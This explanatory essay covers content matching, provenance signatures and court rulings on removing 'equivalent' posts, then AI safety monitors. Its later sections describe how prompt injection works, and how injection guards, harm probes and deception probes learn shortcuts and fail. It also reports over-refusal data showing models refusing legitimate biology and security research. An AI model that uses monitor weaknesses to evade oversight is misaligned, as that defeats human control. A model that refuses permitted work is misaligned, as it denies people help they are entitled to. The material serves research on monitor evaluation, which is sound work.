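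Copyright systems could borrow this design for well-known sources. NASA and NVIDIA have official channels that are as easy to look up as a bank's address, and YouTube could have a person review any claim against those channels before it takes effect. That wouldn't have helped Campbell or Shokin, who wouldn't have been on any list of official sources.

### Signed records of origin

Musicians and photographers who are not on such a list could instead attach evidence of origin to their work. The leading scheme is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how the standard works and where it fails.

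A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes a short record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since, then signs the record with a secret key in a way that ties it to the file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record or the file. When an editor makes a new version, her program can add the earlier version to the record as a source. The record then shows which version came from the other, which a fingerprint can't show.

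But the check shows only that a particular signer vouched for a particular account. Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance data doesn't prove that content is true, and that trust in the data depends on trust in the signer. People can also add a signed record to a file long after it was created. Murphy Rider could have downloaded Campbell's video and signed the copy as his own work or as hers, and the signature would have been technically valid. An earlier dated signature from Campbell would have outweighed it, if she had made one.

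Cameras have a related weakness. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary camera without an internet connection can't provide high-confidence records, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing, and that manufacturers would have to build in secure hardware. Even then, someone can point a secure camera at a screen playing another person's film and get a valid signature showing that the camera recorded those images that day.

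Records also get lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the attached data. Young and colleagues favour adding an invisible watermark to the picture or sound, with a number that leads back to the signed record. They don't consider fingerprints viable for high-confidence results, though investigators may find them useful for manual work. A fingerprint can find a lost record only by likeness, so it can return the record of a similar item instead. In the catalogue that Kazempourradi and colleagues searched, a search for one phone case's record could easily have returned the record of another case with the same artwork.

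A signature also doesn't prove who owns the rights to a work. A wedding photographer may sign a picture and then sell all her rights to the couple. A record company may sign a Bach recording it made and still have no claim on anyone else's performance of the piece. The platform needs contracts and copyright dates, as well as the file's history, to determine ownership.

Signed records would be most useful for deciding when software should wait for more evidence before acting. If Campbell's videos had carried dated signatures from before March 2026, YouTube could have held any automatic claim based on a newer file and asked the claimant for evidence. A missing signature shouldn't count against anyone, since nearly all older recordings lack one, and Young and colleagues warn that authentic work without provenance may lose credibility. Campbell hadn't registered her songs with the recognition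 databases, and there is no reason to think she would have signed them by hand. The scheme will reach musicians like her only if phones and recording software sign files by default.

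## How close a copy must be before the law requires removal

If a platform can't tell from a file whether a post is lawful, a court can decide. But a court usually rules on one post, and by then other users may have spread a dozen versions of it. The law therefore also has to specify which versions the platform must remove and who must compare them with the original.

Suppose a court orders a platform to remove the false claim "Anna Berger took bribes from the builder Holz". Under EU law, a later post can relate to that sentence in one of three ways.

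| Relation | Example | Who judges the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Another user posts the same sentence | Software can find it, and the court has already ruled on it |
| Equivalent | "The builder Holz bribed Anna Berger" | The court describes in its order what counts, and the platform searches for it |
| Merely similar | "Anna Berger took advice from the builder Holz" | The order doesn't cover it, so anyone who objects needs a new complaint or a new ruling |

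The amount of overlap between two sentences doesn't show which of these relations they have. Measured by shared three-word sequences, as in MinHash, the equivalent sentence has a similarity of 1/9 (0.11) to the banned one, and the harmless sentence about advice has a similarity of 3/9 (0.33). A threshold loose enough to catch the equivalent sentence would catch the harmless one too.

### What "equivalent" means in EU law

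In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens and a minimum income for refugees. The link showed a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party's group in parliament, and the user added a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory. Facebook didn't delete the comment when she asked. A Vienna court then ordered the company to stop publishing pictures of her alongside the same claims or claims with an equivalent meaning. An appeal court limited the ban on equivalent claims to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how broad such an order could be.

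EU law forbids member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post. The CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) holds that this ban still allows monitoring in a specific case, such as when a court has examined a particular post and found it illegal. A national court may then order the host to remove identical content, whoever posted it.

A court may also order the host to remove equivalent content, meaning content that is worded slightly differently but whose message is essentially unchanged. Otherwise a user could escape the order by changing a word, and the victim would have to sue again. The order must specify what to look for, such as the name of the person, the circumstances in which the court found the infringement, and the equivalent content. The differences in wording must be small enough that the host doesn't have to make an "independent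 assessment" of the new post.

The CJEU added this last condition to avoid placing an excessive burden on hosts, and it assumed that they could use automated search tools. The condition also leaves the legal judgement with the court. Without it, if someone wrote that Holz had paid for Berger's holiday, the platform would have to determine whether the claim was true and whether it was defamatory.

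According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept", while others welcomed the ruling because it gave hosts more responsibility without requiring them to monitor everything. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports the objection that interpreting a message would still require human assessment. The ruling also allows national courts to issue removal orders that apply worldwide, within the limits of international law, so a mistake about what counts as equivalent could affect users in countries where the court has no other authority.

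The distinction between general and specific monitoring is also less clear in practice than it sounds. Even if software is looking only for posts about Berger and bribes, it has to check every post to find them.

### A post that repeats the claim to deny it

Suppose a neighbour writes: "It is a lie that Anna Berger took bribes from the builder Holz." Her post contains the whole banned sentence, so its similarity by the three-word measure is 6/11, or 0.55, far higher than that of the equivalent accusation. It also contains the names and the allegation that an order would probably list.

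The neighbour's post still isn't equivalent, because its message is the opposite of the banned one. The CJEU says that defamatory content is illegal because of its message, not its wording. The same reasoning should protect a newspaper that quotes the banned sentence in a report on the judgment, although the ruling doesn't discuss quotation. "Identical content" therefore has to mean the whole post, including what the writer says about the quoted words.

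But a search tool that matches only the listed elements will return the neighbour's post, and a person or a program then has to read it. If reading it counts as an independent assessment, the court can't require the platform to do so. The platform could leave up every post with added text, but then an accuser could avoid removal by adding "Unbelievable!" Or it could remove them all. Removing them is probably safer for the company, which can be fined for missing an accusation but usually faces only a complaint for wrongly removing a denial.

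A court can reduce the risk by excluding denials from its order. The platform must then leave the neighbour's post up, but to do so it still has to recognise the post as a denial.

### What the Polish copyright case adds

Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, raising the problem of lawful uploads that resemble infringing ones. The article makes a large sharing platform liable for its users' infringements unless it makes best efforts to get licences, to keep out works that rights holders have identified, and to prevent removed works from being uploaded again. Poland argued that a platform could do this only by filtering uploads, which would restrict free expression.

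In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided on 26 April 2022, the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the largest platforms had no real alternative to automatic filters. It still upheld the article because the directive contains safeguards. Platforms must let users quote, criticise and parody protected works, and efforts to block infringements must not keep lawful uploads offline. The court held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content and so could block lawful uploads.

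The court also applied its limit from the Glawischnig-Piesczek case, that a platform cannot be required to block an upload in advance if it would first have to assess for itself whether the upload is unlawful. It may then have to wait for a rights holder's notice, even though some infringing videos will stay up in the meantime. Users must be able to complain about a block, and a person must review the decision.

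This suggests that platforms should block automatically only when the infringement is obvious from the match and the information the rights holder supplied. Infringement is obvious when someone uploads a complete film that its studio has registered, but not when a review shows twelve seconds of the film, even if the match is certain.

The court didn't say how many lawful uploads a filter may block before it stops being adequate. An auditor would at least have to count them, and an engineer's false-match rate doesn't measure that. In one audit, Content ID flagged nearly half of the videos with free music. A system like that would look hard to defend if it usually blocked the videos it flagged.

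Germany's law implementing Article 17 gives platforms a rule that software can follow. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of somebody else's work, combines that part with other material, takes no more than 15 seconds of film or sound or 160 characters of text, and earns no significant money. Platforms may not block such uploads automatically. If an excerpt is longer, the uploader can mark it as permitted, for example because it is a parody. The rights holder can complain in either case.

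The rule is crude, and a 14-second infringement may stay up until somebody objects. But it doesn't require a program to recognise parody. When the filter can't settle a case, the upload stays online while people argue about it.

### Renate Künast and the sentence she never said

In a television debate in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin got the name of the politician Aygül Özkan wrong. The German Green politician Renate Künast told him that integration begins with "you as a German" remembering another guest's name. By 2015 a picture of Künast was circulating on Facebook with the words "Integration begins with you as a German learning Turkish". *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that somebody had apparently altered her original sentence.

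The true and false quotations begin with the same eight German words. Their similarity by the three-word measure is 6/14, or 0.43, so a loose text match could easily treat them as the same quotation.

Users made many versions of the picture by cropping it, changing the colours, adding frames or typing errors, and sometimes altering only a few pixels, a change nobody could see. Künast reported one post in February 2021, and Meta, then called Facebook, replied that it saw nothing unlawful. In April her lawyer explained that the quotation was false and demanded that Meta remove identical and equivalent pictures across the platform. Meta blocked the post she had reported, then asked her for the addresses of any others.

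She sued that month. Over the next nine months Meta blocked six more posts that she or her lawyers had pointed out, one or a few at a time. One had black bars above and below the picture. Another carried a "false quotation" notice from fact-checkers, but the user who posted it had added insults.

The court of first instance, LG Frankfurt (2022), ruled for Künast on 8 April 2022. It held that once she had clearly described the false quotation, Meta had to look for other copies without being given their web addresses. It defined equivalent pictures as those that give the impression that she said the sentence. A copy with a new frame or caption is therefore still equivalent, but a post that seriously marks the quotation as false is not.

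Both sides agreed that software could find the pictures, including those with captions. Meta had already used automatic matching to block identical and almost identical copies in Germany, and said this was more than the law required. The fact-checkers also told users in a notice that they had checked "the same information" in another post, so Meta was already willing to apply a warning from one post to another.

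Both sides also agreed that software couldn't judge whether a caption distanced the user from the quotation, so a person had to. Meta argued that this human review was the independent assessment that EU law doesn't allow courts to demand. LG Frankfurt answered that it had already assessed whether the false quotation was unlawful, and that a moderator only had to check whether another post presented it as genuine. Meta's moderators had to do this anyway when Künast reported a post herself.

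This distinction is sensible for most captions. A moderator can tell "She belongs behind bars" from "She never said this" without a lawyer. The distinction is harder to apply to irony, such as "Of course she said that, I saw it on Facebook", because the moderator has to interpret the post before applying the ruling.

Meta also warned that it would have to judge the uploads of 2.9 billion users. The court replied that Meta would have to judge only the pictures its software had selected. Suppose the software finds 1,000 posts with the false quotation. In 300, the picture is an unaltered copy, and 20 of those posts expose the quotation as false. In the other 700, the picture has been altered, and 80 of those posts expose the quotation as false.

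- A platform that removes only unaltered copies takes down 280 harmful posts and 20 lawful ones, and leaves 620 harmful posts up.
- A platform that removes every match takes down all 900 harmful posts and all 100 lawful ones.
- A platform whose moderators read each post correctly takes down the 900 and leaves the 100, at a cost of about eight hours if each post takes half a minute.

About eight hours is a small burden for Meta, but other people who are misquoted could seek orders too, and 10,000 orders of that size would take 83,000 hours. The parties agreed in 2022 that software couldn't read captions in this way, but language models have since become much better at it. Meta could now use a model to handle the simple cases and have moderators review the ironic ones.

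The order was also limited to copies on the platform when the judgment became final, and LG Frankfurt said that Meta didn't need an upload filter to comply. A copy posted a week later would fall outside the order's wording, although Künast could report it.

On 25 January 2024 the appeal court in Frankfurt largely upheld the ruling but cancelled the €10,000 in damages, because it didn't consider Meta's failure to delete the posts serious enough. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) reports that the court accepted that a person might have to assess individual posts. The law firm argues that this fits the Glawischnig-Piesczek judgment, which mentions automated tools for finding content but not for assessing it. But the CJEU cited those tools as a reason the host wouldn't need to make an independent assessment, so the point is less settled than the firm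 suggests. HateAid (2024), which supported Künast's case, welcomed the ruling and stressed the court's view that she needed quick and effective protection.

The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which suspended the proceedings on 18 February 2025 to wait for the EU court's decision about Russmedia, a Romanian company, as Etteldorf of the Institute of European Media Law reports. Someone had used a woman's photographs and telephone number on Russmedia's marketplace to advertise sexual services in her name. The company removed the advertisement when she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

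Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026) explains the decision of 2 December 2025, in which the EU court held Russmedia jointly responsible for the woman's personal data. Before publishing advertisements, a marketplace in that position must identify those that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned, has that person's consent, or has another legal basis. It can't rely on the rule that protects hosts until they know about illegal content.

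Such a check looks for the deciding feature itself, so it could stop the first false advertisement, which would not yet be in any bank. But Loschelder notes that Russmedia published anonymous advertisements and claimed broad rights to reuse them, so the ruling may not extend to ordinary posts on a social network. Requiring proof of a politician's consent before anyone could post about them would also make political criticism nearly impossible.

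The German judges suspended the case again on 27 October 2026 because they needed answers about social networks too. They put questions on six points to the EU court, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. They want to know whether a network like Facebook is fully responsible for personal data in its users' posts, and whether it can still claim a host's protection from liability. They also ask whether automated checks of similar content are enough, or whether people must also judge if the content is unlawful.

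Nicolaus reports that Künast told the judges a private person can't hire 30 people to search the world for equivalent posts. That is a strong argument for making the platform search, but it doesn't settle how much judgment the platform must exercise about the posts it finds.

### Identical in America, similar in Britain

The United States chose a narrower duty for intimate pictures. Under the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, people can ask a platform to remove intimate pictures of them published without their consent, including realistic computer-made ones. The platform has 48 hours to act on a valid request and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

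The Take It Down Act doesn't define "known identical copies." A platform could read "identical" as covering only files with the same cryptographic hash. A man could then change one pixel of his former partner's picture and repost it, and she would have to find the new version and file another request, which gives the platform another 48 hours to remove it. A broader reading would treat a resized picture as identical because a person sees no difference. "Known" is also unclear, since a platform that doesn't search for copies may not know about any.

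The narrow wording protects some lawful lookalikes from automatic removal, but not from a mistaken or dishonest request. Two days is little time to check whether a request is genuine. The Act shields platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and it doesn't give the person who posted it a procedure for getting it restored. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove material before they have finished checking the request.

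The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal duty since 19 May 2026. It can treat a failure to comply as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. A platform that removes the reported picture but misses a cropped copy has a better defence than one that ignores requests, because the Act requires only reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

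Ofcom's measures for intimate images go further because they call for perceptual matching, which should still recognize an image after a small edit. Ofcom's codes are recommendations, and a company may meet its legal duties in another way if it can show that its method works.

Matching under the broader duty can still miss a heavily cropped copy or flag an unrelated picture with a similar fingerprint. Ofcom's human checks reduce the risk of such false matches, but the American Act has no similar provision for the copies a platform finds.

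Britain now requires some services to use matching to detect child sexual abuse material, while EU law has mainly allowed companies to do so. Since December 2020, EU privacy rules have protected messages on services such as Messenger in much the same way as telephone calls. A temporary 2021 law let companies scan those messages for known and new abuse material. The EU extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026, so scanning after that date needed a further extension or another legal basis.

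In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan. In November 2025 the member states' governments adopted a negotiating position that left out such orders but would let voluntary scanning continue. The argument is only partly about accuracy. Copies of a known abuse image nearly always deserve the same label, so they are the best case for a broad matching duty. But to find them in private messages, even a company with a perfect matcher would have to examine the messages of people whom nobody suspects.

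## AI monitors that learn what violations look like

An AI company that wants to stop its model from helping with a cyberattack uses a monitor, a program that reads requests, answers or the model's internal states and flags those it scores as harmful. The company can't rely on a bank of known violations because people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. Like other classifiers, a monitor learns from labelled examples, and it gives a new request a high score if it has features that were common in harmful examples and rare in harmless ones.

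A monitor does not use a reference item, but it still depends on a version of the carry-over premise. Whatever separated the two groups of training examples must also separate harmful requests from harmless ones when the monitor is in use. A word, topic or format can separate the training examples without reliably indicating whether a new request is harmful.

### A word that stands in for harm

Suppose developers collect 1,000 requests for help with attacks and 1,000 ordinary requests about recipes, holidays and homework. The word "exploit" appears in 95% of the first group and 1% of the second. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a request. The weight of "exploit" is

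ln(0.95 / 0.01) = 4.55

which multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 95. On this collection, flagging every request with the word would catch 950 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, a precision of 99%.

The company then sells the model to security researchers, who look for weaknesses in software so that its owners can repair them. "Exploit" appears in 60% of their harmless requests. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Flagging every request that contains the word catches 95 of these, but also flags 59,940 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to 95/60,035, or about 0.16%. A request picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the flag is nearly useless.

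If the developers had used the researchers' requests as their harmless examples, the weight would have been ln(0.95 / 0.60), or 0.46, and the classifier would have had to rely on other features. Real monitors use thousands of features and take the context of words into account, so few should fail this badly, though some do.

### Harmless sentences with "ignore" in them

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's. Many of these attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tested whether programs that guard against injections had simply learned to flag words like "ignore".

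To build a test called NotInject, the researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in ordinary text. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed the words that didn't fit. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. In one example from the paper, a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code, and ProtectAIv2, one of the best guards of the time, classed the question as an attack.

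| Program | Harmless trigger-word sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first column means little without the second, since a program that never flagged anything would score 0% in the first. LlamaGuard3 scores close to 0% but misses seven in ten attacks. PromptGuard also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words explain only some of its false alarms.

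InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, is Li and Liu's own guard. They trained a first version and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time (a token is a word or part of one). A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard from scratch with these sentences added to the training data. The rate of wrong flags on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the guard caught slightly more attacks. A standard method for suppressing such biases reduced wrong flags almost as much, but cut the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%.

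The gain may be somewhat inflated because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, apparently from the same instructions. The guard may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style.

Newer programs do much better on NotInject, but like LlamaGuard3 they look for harmful content in general, so this doesn't show that injection detectors have improved. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of them flagged none of the sentences, while the worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

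### Bread and bombs

Many developers now use probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. Since the model evidently represents the text's meaning, you might expect a probe to respond to that meaning as well as the wording.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but many became far less accurate on unfamiliar collections. One probe, reading a version of Google's Gemma 3, went from 99.4% accuracy to catching none of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases did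 nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections.

The researchers then had a language model replace only the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the innocent versions, but at most 17% once these were reworded to remove the form of the original requests. The probes had learned how people phrase harmful requests. They had also learned trigger words, so they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

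Wang and colleagues found the fault in three types of classifier and conclude that it is inherent in probing, but their experiments don't quite establish that. The harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions, and few of them would have resembled a request for a bomb. A probe using any type of classifier could therefore classify the training examples almost perfectly by learning only the form of harmful requests.

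They also asked the language models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the information was available for a probe to use. But they report this result only for ordinary requests and openly harmful ones, not for the requests about bread, which would have been a harder test.

### The same conversation without the attack

A year later, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed how much probes depend on their training examples. The probes in the study monitor AI agents, which are models that read emails, open files and make payments for a user. When a probe flags suspicious text, a slower program checks it.

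Researchers usually train such a probe by comparing the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked run. But in the simulation they use, injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath gave a classifier seven numbers about position and length, and none about the text's content. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, was between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

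To see what the real probes had learned, the researchers built contrast pairs. For each attack, they took the same moment from a run without the attack, and made a version that replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. They added cases like these to the training data as harmless examples. They also added other moments from runs without attacks, and some attacks in plain text. They kept harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, out of the training data and used them only for testing. The table shows the median share of cases that the probes flagged across six models.

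| Case | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar, with contrast pairs | New applications, usual training | New, with contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no attack | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

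Most of this large improvement came from the data. Changing the type of classifier also contributed. That change alone lowered the 80% in the first row to 59%.

The last row shows a drawback of the new probes. At the default threshold, they missed 42% of the plain-text attacks in applications that were not in their training data. They still ranked those attacks above harmless text more reliably than the old probes did, so a lower threshold would catch some of the attacks they missed.

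Each kind of contrast mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. When the researchers added only the moments without attacks, the probes flagged 22% of such moments but still flagged 89% of the harmless notices. When they added only the notices, the probes flagged 37% of the moments without attacks and 12% of the notices. Developers therefore have to think of a shortcut before they can train it away, although the better results on instructions to people suggest that some of the benefit extends to cases nobody planned for.

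Even a good probe produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 1% of a million texts are attacks, it catches 9,500 and raises 9,900 false alarms. If only 100 of the million are attacks, it catches 95 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe runs. Unsafe runs are probably rarer in everyday use than in tests, so the share of false alarms would be higher there.

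### Telling a lie from a line in a play

Some developers hope to use probes to detect when a model is lying. Researchers disagree about whether existing probes respond to lies or just to situations in which people tend to lie.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that other researchers had trained to recognise deception in the model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model tasks in which it said false things without trying to fool anyone. Both probes flagged at least 87% of the answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers only, or reciting a line as an actor. In one such line, the model played a student telling a teacher that his grandmother had urgent surgery. From a real student the sentence would be a lie, so the two uses form a contrast pair with identical words.

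Yet the probes flagged fewer than 36% of the answers in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. Probes that responded to any text about deception should have flagged most of those too. Some of the paraphrases included honest remarks ("Here's a paraphrased version"), which may explain the low rate, because Gupta and colleagues averaged the score over the whole answer. One of the two probes flagged a medieval peasant with false beliefs 96% of the time, while the other did so 4% of the time. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusions to these probes.

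The training data are again a likely cause. Researchers often train deception probes on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that such probes could still distinguish the two instructions on inserted text that gave the model nothing to lie about. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more favorable, concluding that probes trained on instruction pairs detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. An instruction to deceive usually produces an intent to deceive, so only tests that separate the two can show which one the probes detect. The same paper recommends probes for narrow types of deception. On one dataset, this approach raised AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697, which is still weak.

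Researchers also disagree about what a probe should flag. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. They count a character's false statements as lies if the model contradicts them when it speaks as itself, because a user sees the same falsehood either way. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false statements as honest. A probe that flags a role-played character's false statements can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so researchers have to choose which feature makes a statement a lie before they can count the probe's errors.

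Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would get these cases backwards. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. The researchers designed both the new probe and the tests, so it would be useful to try the probe on tests designed by others.

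A monitor can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified reports when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

### Tests that reward a careful refusal

Even without a separate monitor, a language model can mistake a harmless request for a harmful one and refuse it. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, including the question about killing a Python process. It also includes unsafe counterparts, so that a model can't do well just by agreeing to everything. OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, found that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests hate speech detectors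 for similar mistakes. Of its 29 kinds of test, 11 use text that isn't hateful, such as a reclaimed slur or a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, built such a test for biology. They wrote 47 sets of three research requests. Each set used the same task with three different proteins. For example, the first request might ask for help designing a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, the second to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third to a toxin on an American list of dangerous agents. In May 2026 they sent each request five times to each of 19 models. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

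| Model | Human protein | Protein from a dangerous microbe | Listed agent or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Refusals of the human proteins are plainly mistakes. These refusals more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while the refusal rate in the last column was already 100% and couldn't improve.

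For Anthropic's models, the type of task seems to have served as a proxy for danger. For human proteins, they refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a filter with a few standard replies, not from the model's reasoning about each case. If so, a better model behind the same filter would refuse just as often.

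The last column is harder to interpret than the first because the researchers' main score counts every refusal there as correct, even though they wrote those requests as legitimate research too. A molecule that binds to a toxin could be a starting point for an antidote. Grok gets the best score because it refused few requests in the first column and most of those in the last, but a scientist working on antidotes might well prefer Gemini. The researchers work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence. The AI companies have released newer models since the study.

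*SteerBench-Work* (2026) found a similar tendency to refuse in ordinary office work, where models had to decide whether to go ahead with an action. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Its developers chose many of the cases to provoke needless refusals, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Some caution is also reasonable, since a needless refusal usually does less harm than a payment to a fraudster.

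### What a low average can hide

AI companies can reply that tests full of lookalikes exaggerate the problem, because most people never write anything that resembles an attack. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with biological and other weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In early 2026 it reported that a successor, which uses a probe as its first stage, refused 0.05% of traffic. Google also trains against lookalikes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists the errors the developers tried to minimise, including false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that are difficult to tell from harmful ones.

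These rates are impressive, and most users will never notice the filters, but these averages, like Meta's for its moderation models, don't show which users the errors affect. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%. If protein engineers sent 1,000 of the million requests and received 400 of the refusals, the filter wrongly refused 40% of their requests and about 0.01% of everyone else's. An engineer who depends on the model would find it almost useless, despite the low average.

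Such errors also repeat for the same person. A security researcher writes about malicious software every working day, so she can be wrongly flagged many times, whereas a false match between two photographs may never happen to the same person again. If she uses a multi-step AI agent, a single refusal can stop the job. With a 1% chance of refusal at each of 50 independent steps, 39% of her jobs would fail.

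No company has published refusal rates by profession that would show how common this is, so the evidence from security is mostly anecdotal. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that researchers using Claude had to restart whole sessions because something earlier in the conversation caused the filter to reject even simple follow-up messages. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code about a computer worm that targets Claude Code and getting a notice that the question violated Anthropic's policy. The filters have also blocked AI safety researchers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of catching sabotage by AI agents, but left Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because it blocked too many of the researchers' requests.

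In an earlier version of its help page on cyber safeguards, Anthropic said that it blocked some kinds of security work by default and acknowledged that many practitioners do such work legitimately. OpenAI likewise warned that its filters might affect security professionals while it adjusted them.

### Checking who is asking

A request to analyse malware may look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from the criminals who attacked the hospital. Both companies therefore also check who is asking, much as the phishing detector Phishpedia checks a page's address as well as its appearance.

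OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also offered a version of its model that refuses legitimate security work less often. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals for tasks including analysing malware and searching for vulnerabilities. It still blocks password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

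Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of access to its newest models instead of one.

Vetting can help even the people who never apply. In the example with the word "exploit", suppose that approved researchers send 90,000 of the 100,000 requests and none of the harmful ones. The company can switch the rule off for those researchers. Among the remaining 10,000 requests, the rule still catches the same 95 harmful ones and wrongly flags 60% of the other 9,900, which is 5,940. Precision is still very low, but it rises from 0.16% to 1.6% without any change to the classifier.

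The programmes leave gaps, however. Independent researchers can get only the "Defense" level from Anthropic, and users of its free plan can't apply. The earlier version of the help page also required applicants to let Anthropic retain their data, which may be impossible for a firm that has promised its clients secrecy. OpenAI doesn't allow approved companies to pass access on to their own customers. A student with one question about a computer worm is unlikely to go through verification. And since both programmes are for security work, they don't help a biologist who wants to design an enzyme.

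In September 2026 Anthropic told one applicant that approved users might still hit false positives and provided a form for reporting them, according to a letter that Fintable (2026) published. A verified identity also doesn't prove a lawful purpose. OpenAI's approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but the text of a request doesn't necessarily show whose system it concerns.

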